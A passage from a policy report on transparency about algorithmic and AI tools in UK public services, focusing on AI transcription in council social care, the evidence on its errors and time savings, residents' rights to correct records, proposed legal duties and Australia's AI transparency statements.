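The mandate covers tools that central government bodies are "currently using", but MHCLG is building Local Transcribe for councils, which are exempt. On a strict reading, nobody would have to publish a record for it. The obvious solution is for MHCLG to publish one about the software when the private beta begins, and for each council to add an account of how its officers use it.

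### What social workers found in their notes

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on care. They also spoke to experts from industry and universities. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in February 2026 at CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

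In the most serious example, a tool indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, though the client had "at no point" discussed them. The social worker found the mistake before filing the note. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the worker as saying that "if I hadn't checked that", it could have had consequences later. Others found wrong names, or details about pets and the weather that obscured a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

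Some social workers skimmed the AI draft for about two minutes before pasting it into the council's system, while others compared it line by line with their memory of the conversation and saved no time. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. The most likely explanation is that people overestimate how many errors they catch.

Councils' rules varied too. Bruff said some had banned the tools from statutory work, while others used them wherever they could. Some police forces did not allow the tools in joint meetings with social workers and children. A social worker could therefore use the tool on a morning home visit but have to take notes by hand that afternoon.

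Thirty-nine interviews can show what kinds of mistake occur, but not how often. The models have also improved since 2025 and probably make fewer mistakes now. Handwritten notes have gaps too, because a social worker who writes up four visits on a Friday evening will forget things. To compare the two methods fairly, evaluators would need to record visits, have some social workers write notes by hand and others correct an AI draft, and check both sets of notes against the recordings. None of the evaluations described here made this comparison.

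### How much time the tools save

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, gave the most impressive figure at the same webinar. His council tried Magic Notes in its adult protection team, then offered it to all its social work staff. The table shows his estimate alongside the others.

| Evaluation | Who funded or ran it | Evidence | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute in central government | i.AI, which built the tool | Early user tests, with the full analysis still unpublished | One hour per 60-minute meeting |
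| Minute in councils | Central government supplied the tool free, i.AI researched its use and the LGA provided two advisers | Users' and councils' estimates | Half of note-taking time for some users |
| Magic Notes in Dumfries and Galloway | The council, a customer of Beam | Staff reports and council data | "Up to nine hours a week on average" |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, funds the institute | Interviews | From nothing to half the time spent on documents |

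Morgan's figure could be an average or a maximum. It also comes from a single team. Only about 300 of the 1,100 staff the council trained now use the tool regularly, and they are probably the ones it helps most. Once the tool has been in full use for a year, Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time, which should give better evidence.

The LGA's cost figures suggest a smaller benefit from Minute. Transcribing a meeting cost £0.50, and total running costs were below £3 per user per month, so the average user recorded fewer than six meetings a month. Even if each recording saved an hour, the average user would save less than six hours a month, which would still be excellent value for under £3.

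Three of the four sources in the table had built, promoted or chosen the tool they assessed. This may explain why they measured time and satisfaction but did not publish error rates, though it doesn't make their figures wrong. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that studies of AI productivity report ranges instead of single headline figures, and that they track errors and service quality, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*.

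The independent interviews support the claim that many staff benefit. Social workers told the institute that they could look at the person in front of them instead of a laptop, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Whether residents benefit depends on how councils use the time saved. Morgan said he would not use it to cut costs, but that some other areas had given social workers more cases.

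### When a meeting summary becomes part of a decision

There are two plausible ways to apply the ATRS tests of significant influence and public effect to a care assessment.

The narrower reading requires no record. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* excludes "ad-hoc usage" of language models by individual civil servants to transcribe and summarise meetings. Morgan describes Magic Notes as a "Dictaphone and a typist", and nobody would expect a public record for either. The social worker hears the whole conversation, corrects the draft and decides what to recommend. If every document an official reads counted as an influence, almost any office software would need a record.

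The broader reading relies on the policy's reason for the exclusion, that such use involves "no significant decision or direct public interaction". A care assessment helps determine whether somebody is eligible for support, so it has a public effect, and a summary that assists the assessor can count as a significant influence. The policy also requires a record for tools that summarise the public's consultation replies for officials. A transcription tool in a care assessment does similar work, except that it first converts the resident's speech to text.

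The broader reading fits the wording better when the summary goes into an assessment. Newcastle's use is hardly ad hoc, since its 12-month project covers up to 6,000 hours of recordings. The council reports that the results "inform" care planning and assessments. A summary leaves out parts of the conversation that a dictaphone would record, and the person who approves the funding may not have been at the visit. The same argument applies to the Home Office's trial of asylum interview summaries.

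The narrower reading still applies to team meetings and staff supervision. Routine visit notes are borderline, but a council need not classify each one, because each record covers a tool, and one use within scope is enough to justify a record.

The case is even clearer for tools that draft formal documents. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Use AI technologies* describes a trial of Magic Notes to write first drafts of education, health and care plans, which set out the support a child with special educational needs must receive. If the tool changes "weekly speech therapy" to "access to speech therapy" and nobody notices, the parents will find it much harder to insist on weekly sessions.

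Other bodies have interpreted the standard broadly. An inspectorate's record, *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, covers a model that helps draft reports only after inspectors have made their decisions. The body that advises on AI in Welsh health and social care has endorsed the ATRS for tools with a "direct or indirect public effect", according to the Welsh Government's *AI Commission health and social care endorses Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The word "indirect" would easily cover a case note that somebody later uses in an assessment.

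English councils don't have to follow either reading, although the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages them to complete a record for every tool that meets the criteria. Bruff and his colleagues want councils to register their transcription tools so that residents and decision-makers know when AI may have helped write a care record.

Newcastle published its record in December 2025. The June 2026 list of organisations on *Algorithmic transparency records* includes nine councils but not Newcastle, so at least ten had published. Newcastle names the speech and language models, admits that strong accents or unusual speech could lead to unfair outcomes, and explains what happens if someone objects. But it lists no equality assessment and has not put its data protection impact assessment online. It also states in one field that Magic Notes integrates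 with its case management systems, and in another that the tool does not integrate with other council systems.

### Consent and notice

In the Minute trial, some councils required explicit consent to transcription and others relied on a different legal basis. Both approaches can be lawful, because data protection law allows the use of health data to provide social care without consent, subject to safeguards such as a duty of confidentiality. A contributor to the discussion *The Use of AI Transcription in Assessments* argues that consent must be explicit because the conversations include health information, which is true if the council relies on consent.

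Consent is not always a strong protection, because someone who needs help washing may not feel free to refuse a request from the person assessing them. Newcastle asks for verbal consent and promises that anyone who objects will get the same access to care, with the social worker taking notes by hand. This arrangement is sensible, provided staff explain it before recording and have time to take the notes.

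Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that being recorded could upset children who had been through police interviews, and that they would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia. A child who is afraid to speak up may not refuse even when refusing is easy, so the social worker sometimes has to decide not to ask to record.

Camden's notice and Harrow Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM* open with almost identical wording, explaining that the tool will record and transcribe conversations, then produce a summary and a list of actions. Sharing a clear text saves work, but each council has to adapt it to its own checks and deletion dates. Residents also need to hear the main points in person, because few people read a privacy notice before a social worker calls.

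*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's attitudes into four types, from enthusiasts to the resistant. Meers told the CELCIS webinar about the experiment behind this work, in which carers in England read one of three randomly assigned accounts of a care assessment. The accounts included either handwritten notes, an AI summary that a social worker checked, or an AI summary with no mention of a check.

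Ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when there was no mention of anyone checking the notes. When a check was mentioned, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as an individual. Most of those who commented were willing to accept the tools if they had clear information, a chance to consent and an assurance that somebody checked the notes. The carers presumably imagined a more thorough check than a two-minute skim, so councils should tell residents what the check involves.

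### Correcting an AI-written record

In England, a council must give an adult a written record of their needs assessment, but it does not routinely send every case note behind it. A resident who suspects a mistake can make a free subject access request for the notes. The council normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. The resident may want to ask specifically for the recording, the transcript and the AI's first draft, if the council still has them.

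The resident can then ask the council to correct inaccurate personal data, which works best for facts. If the note records that she can climb the stairs but the recording shows she said the opposite, the council should correct the note. If the social worker wrote that she "seemed confused", the council may keep this as a professional opinion, but she can ask it to add her disagreement. She can also ask the council to restrict its use of the disputed information while it checks.

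Correcting the note does not automatically change a decision that relied on it, so she should ask for a review of the assessment at the same time. If the council refuses, she can complain about the care decision to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, or complain about the data to the Information Commission.

Beam deletes Newcastle's recordings and transcripts after 120 days at most. If a resident receives her assessment on day 100 and notices a mistake on day 125, she will have no recording to check it against. Early deletion protects her privacy but removes the best evidence of what was said. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* recommends preserving both the source and the AI's draft when a record may affect someone's rights or care. Councils could limit the privacy risk by sending residents the note promptly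 and giving them a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, to challenge it before deleting the recording.

In the appeals and review section of its ATRS record, Newcastle's council covers only what happens if somebody objects to the use of Magic Notes. The record does not explain what a resident can do if she agreed to the recording and later finds a mistake in the note.

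## Proposals to replace policy with a legal duty

Newcastle's ATRS record does not explain how residents can correct an AI-written care note. This omission broke no rule, and the council could lawfully have published no record at all. Three proposals would replace some of this discretion with law. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took a bill on public sector algorithms through the House of Lords in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Open Rights Group each called for wider rules on AI.

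Lord Clement-Jones's first attempt to create a legal duty, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL]* (2021), is dated 29 November 2021, the same day as the first version of the ATRS. In 2022, a Lords committee studying technology in the justice system wanted the standard to become compulsory and grow into a register of public sector algorithms, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that would have legally required departments to use the ATRS, but the bill lapsed at the 2024 general election.

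### One AI law and one regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions before it reported on 14 September 2026. It concluded that people often do not know when AI affects them, so they cannot seek a remedy. The public sector uses it pointed to include benefit fraud detection, predictive policing and live facial recognition (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

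In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill that sorts systems by risk. Simple administrative tasks would face light rules. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, would be illegal. Developers and suppliers would also have to check for unacceptable risks, so Mobysoft, which supplies Camden's rent arrears software, could have legal duties of its own.

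Where AI can significantly affect people, organisations would have to disclose that they use it and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". They could do this through a public record, a letter to the person affected, or both. The committee's summary of its plans does not mention the ATRS, so it is unclear whether a public record would be enough. The quoted wording is also fairly undemanding, since DWP could meet it by explaining that it uses its model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, without explaining why the model flagged a particular claimant.

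A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, take concerns from the public and punish breaches. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, because a person can be part of the process without being meaningfully involved.

The plan's main weakness for public services is its focus on AI, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes broadly as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The Home Office's visa routing system applies fixed rules, and a minister has told Parliament that it is not AI. A council's points system for tenants would probably fall outside the plan too.

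The government had until 14 November to reply. It had not done so by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Its ten signatories, who include the heads of the Public Law Project and Big Brother Watch, want a bill that contains no exemptions weakening the protection of rights. Read strictly, this demand could rule out much of the secrecy around fraud models.

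### Lord Clement-Jones's bill

Lord Clement-Jones's bill had only 12 clauses and applied only to public authorities, but it defined a system much more broadly. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* covers any tool or statistical model that public authorities use to inform, recommend or make an administrative decision about a service user. That would include visa routing and probably Camden's list of tenants to call.

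A public authority would have had to:

1. complete a transparency record before buying or using a system, and publish it within 30 days of completing it;
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment, including a bias assessment and independent scrutiny of the system's accuracy, and publish it within 30 days of getting the results;
3. put a notice on a public register by the time use began, and arrange to give people a personalised explanation of how and why it reached a decision about them;
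4. monitor and audit the system, and normally keep its logs for at least five years.

The logs would have to record whether officials followed each recommendation. If officials followed 4,950 of 5,000, the tool might be very good, or the officials might be approving whatever it suggested. An auditor could check a sample to find out. The ATRS template does not include the number of recommendations followed. The bill would not have required authorities to publish it either, but a resident could have requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

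The bill would also have banned systems that an authority could not properly assess because of contract terms, technical barriers or intellectual property. Camden probably could not have used RentSense on the terms in its ATRS record, since Mobysoft would not explain how the software ranks tenants. A small council has little power to change a supplier's terms, but if every council made the same demand, the supplier would have to explain its product or lose their business.

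The drafting left some large gaps. The bill applied only to systems that authorities developed or bought from six months after it became law, so the DWP model that went live in 2022 could have stayed outside the bill until DWP replaced the model. The bill extended to Wales but seems to have missed Welsh councils, because it took its list of authorities from a part of the Equality Act that covers English councils, down to parish councils. Welsh councils are in a different part of the Act. The bill exempted national security but not crime detection, so ministers would have had to deal with fraud models when they set the form of the records.

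The bill did not provide for a regulator or fines. A minister would have had to make sure people could challenge decisions through an independent dispute service. But if a council failed to publish, a resident would probably have had to seek judicial review.

The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025 and sent it to the Commons, where it made no further progress before the session ended in 2026. It had no government support, and few private members' bills become law without it.

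### The Open Rights Group's eight measures

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, argues that members of the public should not have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords. Two of its eight proposed measures are about buying and building technology: avoiding dependence on one supplier and developing open-source alternatives.

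The other six are mostly about checking systems at each stage. Before deployment, a public body would assess the effects on equality, data protection and the human rights most at stake in that service. Approval of a high-risk system would expire under a "sunset clause". Camden planned a six-month pilot of RentSense but still listed the software as a pilot 17 months after publishing its record. An expiry date could have made the council review the results before continuing.

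Each approval would cover only a specified use. A council with permission to use a transcription tool for team meetings would need fresh approval before using it to draft a disabled child's education plan. Public bodies would also have to report incidents, such as when a tool wrongly indicated that a social worker's client had suicidal thoughts. At present, a social worker can correct such an error without other councils learning of it.

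Regular audits could provide expert evidence for judicial reviews, where judges rarely settle technical disputes themselves. An independent authority accountable to Parliament would oversee this process. Its powers would include blocking deployments and requiring audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

To show public support, the paper cites a survey in which 72 per cent of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. That is good evidence that people want some regulation, but it does not show which of these laws they would choose or what they would give up for it.

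### Who would gain what

The table compares the proposals with the present ATRS mandate.

| | ATRS mandate | Joint Committee | Lord Clement-Jones's bill | Open Rights Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Departments and some arm's-length bodies | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Public authorities, including English councils | Mainly public bodies, with responsibilities for suppliers |
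| What they must publish | A record for each tool, with exemptions | The fact that they use AI, and what for | A record, an impact assessment and a register entry | The basis for awarding contracts (a public register is not among the eight measures) |
| Who enforces it | Officials, mainly through spending controls | A new regulator that can impose sanctions | No regulator, so mainly the courts | A new authority that can block systems |
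| What a wronged person can do | Use existing complaint routes | Take concerns to the regulator | Get an explanation and use a dispute service | Use existing routes, with audits as evidence |

The bill would do the most for an individual resident. A tenant in Rotherham, where the council uses RentSense but has not published an ATRS record, could find the software on a register once the council bought it again under the new law. If the software contributed to a decision to take her to court for arrears, she could ask for an explanation. The bill would help her less if the council ignored the law. The committee's regulator would be useful in that case, and Parliament could combine the two proposals.

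A regulator would need money and expertise as well as legal powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that, in February 2026, regulators told the Joint Committee they needed more funding and closer co-operation. At least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI.

### The case against a duty

Opponents of the bill mostly shared its aims. In the Lords debates, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), the Conservative spokesman, Viscount Camrose, agreed that public bodies should be fair, transparent and accountable in using these systems, but worried about the cost of proving that they were. Baroness Lane-Fox, who was sympathetic to the bill, understood that Canada had found similar rules "very heavy and difficult" to put into practice, but Lord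 Clement-Jones, who had based his bill on the Canadian rules, thought them "perfectly practical".

For a small council, the impact assessments would cost far more than the records. By the government's estimate, a record takes three to five hours once a team has the facts, so a district council with eight tools would need 24 to 40 hours. If an independent check of each tool cost £10,000, the council would pay £80,000. That check might be reasonable for software that costs £160,000 a year, but it would be disproportionate for a £3,000 subscription. Councils could share one technical assessment of a common product, though each would still need to consider its own residents. The committee's risk levels would also reduce the cost, because low-risk tools would not need the full process.

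Camrose was right to worry about pilots. The bill exempted systems in test environments, but not a trial like Camden's with real tenants. Requiring independent scrutiny of accuracy before such a trial is partly circular, because the council runs the trial to find out how accurate the tool is for its tenants. A better rule would require a short record and an equality check before the trial, and the full assessment before a long contract. Exempting pilots altogether would go too far, because South Wales Police may have scanned half a million faces during its pilot.

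Camrose's objection that rules date quickly is weaker. He argued that authorities could not reassess systems that change daily, but the bill required a new assessment only when a system's functionality or scope changed. It did not define functionality, however, and a new version of a language model can behave quite differently while doing the same job. A bigger problem is that both Houses would have had to approve regulations setting the form of the record, which might have delayed improvements like those the government made in version 4 of the ATRS template. The committee preferred to put broad principles in the Act and details in codes of practice, which avoids this problem.

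In 2024 the Cabinet Office gave the standard's immaturity as a reason not to legislate, but promised to reconsider once the standard had matured (Parallel Parliament). The template has since reached its fourth version and the repository holds 157 records, so this reason is now weaker.

Baroness Jones, the minister who answered the debate, argued that the bill would largely duplicate the ATRS and data protection law. She had a good point about decisions that software makes alone, but the safeguards in data protection law do not cover tools that score cases for an official who really decides. Her argument is stronger on paperwork, because a council could end up writing a data protection assessment, an equality assessment, an algorithmic impact assessment and a transparency record about the same software, though an Act could let one document satisfy several duties.

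A broader objection is that the law should regulate harms rather than technology. A family wrongly refused housing is just as badly off whether the mistake came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or an official. Jones made a related point when she described data protection law as technology-neutral. The Conservatives wanted public bodies to have due regard to the white paper's five principles and choose how to meet them, perhaps with the help of the ATRS.

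A duty to consider the principles would suit councils with very different staff and services, but a council could consider the transparency principle, publish nothing and still comply. Camrose also suggested using the white paper's definition of AI, which is poorly suited to regulating harms because it would exclude simple points systems. Laws about harm usually take effect in practice when somebody notices the harm, while a duty to publish applies earlier. The two kinds of law are compatible, and a duty to publish can cover any kind of software, as the ATRS does.

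### What councils have asked for

The Local Government Association does not appear to have taken a public position on making the ATRS compulsory for councils. In 2023 the association and its partners asked for common AI standards across the public sector, and in 2026 councils told MHCLG that they lacked clear minimum expectations. A short compulsory record would be consistent with both. But councils also complained of overstretched staff and asked for money, so many might oppose an unfunded duty. Under its "new burdens" policy, central government is supposed to cover the cost of extra duties it places on councils.

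Ministers have not always been clear about which bodies the current policy covers. In February 2025 Lord Leong told peers that the mandate focused on large departments, some 85 arm's-length bodies "and local authorities", although the policy does not cover councils.

Ministers might not need a new Act to make English councils disclose their algorithmic tools. A 1980 Act lets ministers issue a code on what councils should publish about their work and make parts of it compulsory. Regulations under that Act already require councils to publish their spending over £500, and the government could probably add a short list of algorithmic tools to what they must publish. This would not bind police forces or hospitals, or give anyone a right to an explanation, but it would be quicker than waiting for an AI Bill.

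### Australia's compulsory statements

Since February 2025, a government policy with no penalties has required most Australian federal departments and many agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) tested how well the policy was working after six months.

The researchers first ran automated Google searches of government websites, as a member of the public with some technical skill might do. They then took a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of them to websites and searched those sites with software and by hand. Finally, they compared their results with a list of 92 bodies from the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy. In total, they found 110 statements, some of them voluntary.

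The statements were hard to find. The government recommended a link in each website's main menu, but very few bodies had one. There was no central collection of statements and no public list of which bodies had to publish one. A failed search did not prove that a statement was missing. The researchers could not find the Bureau of Meteorology's statement in October 2025 but found it in November, probably because the bureau had moved to a new website.

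The share of required statements that are missing depends on which bodies the policy covers. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that might have been in scope. If all 30 were in scope, between a fifth and a quarter of the required statements were missing. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), the agency considers the 30 out of scope and thought every body on its own list had complied. But that list included a health agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers found neither a statement nor a website for it.

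Many of the published statements revealed little. Fourteen did not address human oversight at all, and half of those came from bodies that used AI. In five cases the researchers could not tell whether the body was using AI. (One member of the team classified all 110, so another reader might have judged a few differently.)

Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the government's wording. The Treasury, for example, ruled out any AI that members of the public might deal with directly, or that might affect them significantly, "without human intervention". This could mean either that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, or that AI significantly affects people but an official is involved. The Treasury had followed the rule, which combined several questions in one sentence. Weatherall and colleagues recommend asking separately about contact with the public, significant effects and automated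 decisions.

### What carries over to the UK

The study provides evidence about policies that, like the ATRS mandate, carry no penalties, so it cannot show how well an Act would work. Such policies can still get results. Dozens of Australian bodies published statements within about six months, while UK departments and agencies had published at most 23 ATRS records after nearly a year. But this comparison favours Australia, because one general statement for a whole agency is much easier to write than a detailed record for every tool.

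The difficulty of finding statements mostly does not apply to the ATRS, since the UK has a searchable repository, but the problem of vague answers does. The ATRS team checks that records are clear and complete, yet DWP still described the risks of its advances model as "minimal concerns". A legal duty to fill in the same template would not by itself have produced a better answer, because someone would also need the power to reject a vague one.

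One advantage of Australia's policy is that every body it binds must publish a statement, even if it has nothing to report, and 14 said that they did not use AI. People who know which bodies must publish can therefore spot a missing statement. They cannot spot a missing ATRS record in the same way, because departments do not have to report that they have no tools.

Parliament could fix this by requiring every public body, including councils, to state each year how many in-scope tools it uses, even if it uses none. A district council with none would need to write one sentence. If another council reported six tools but had published two records, its residents would know to ask about the other four.

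Australia will soon provide a better test of whether agencies disclose more when the law requires it. From 10 December 2026, its privacy law will require many federal agencies to publish information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. Researchers could compare those policies with the 2025 statements.
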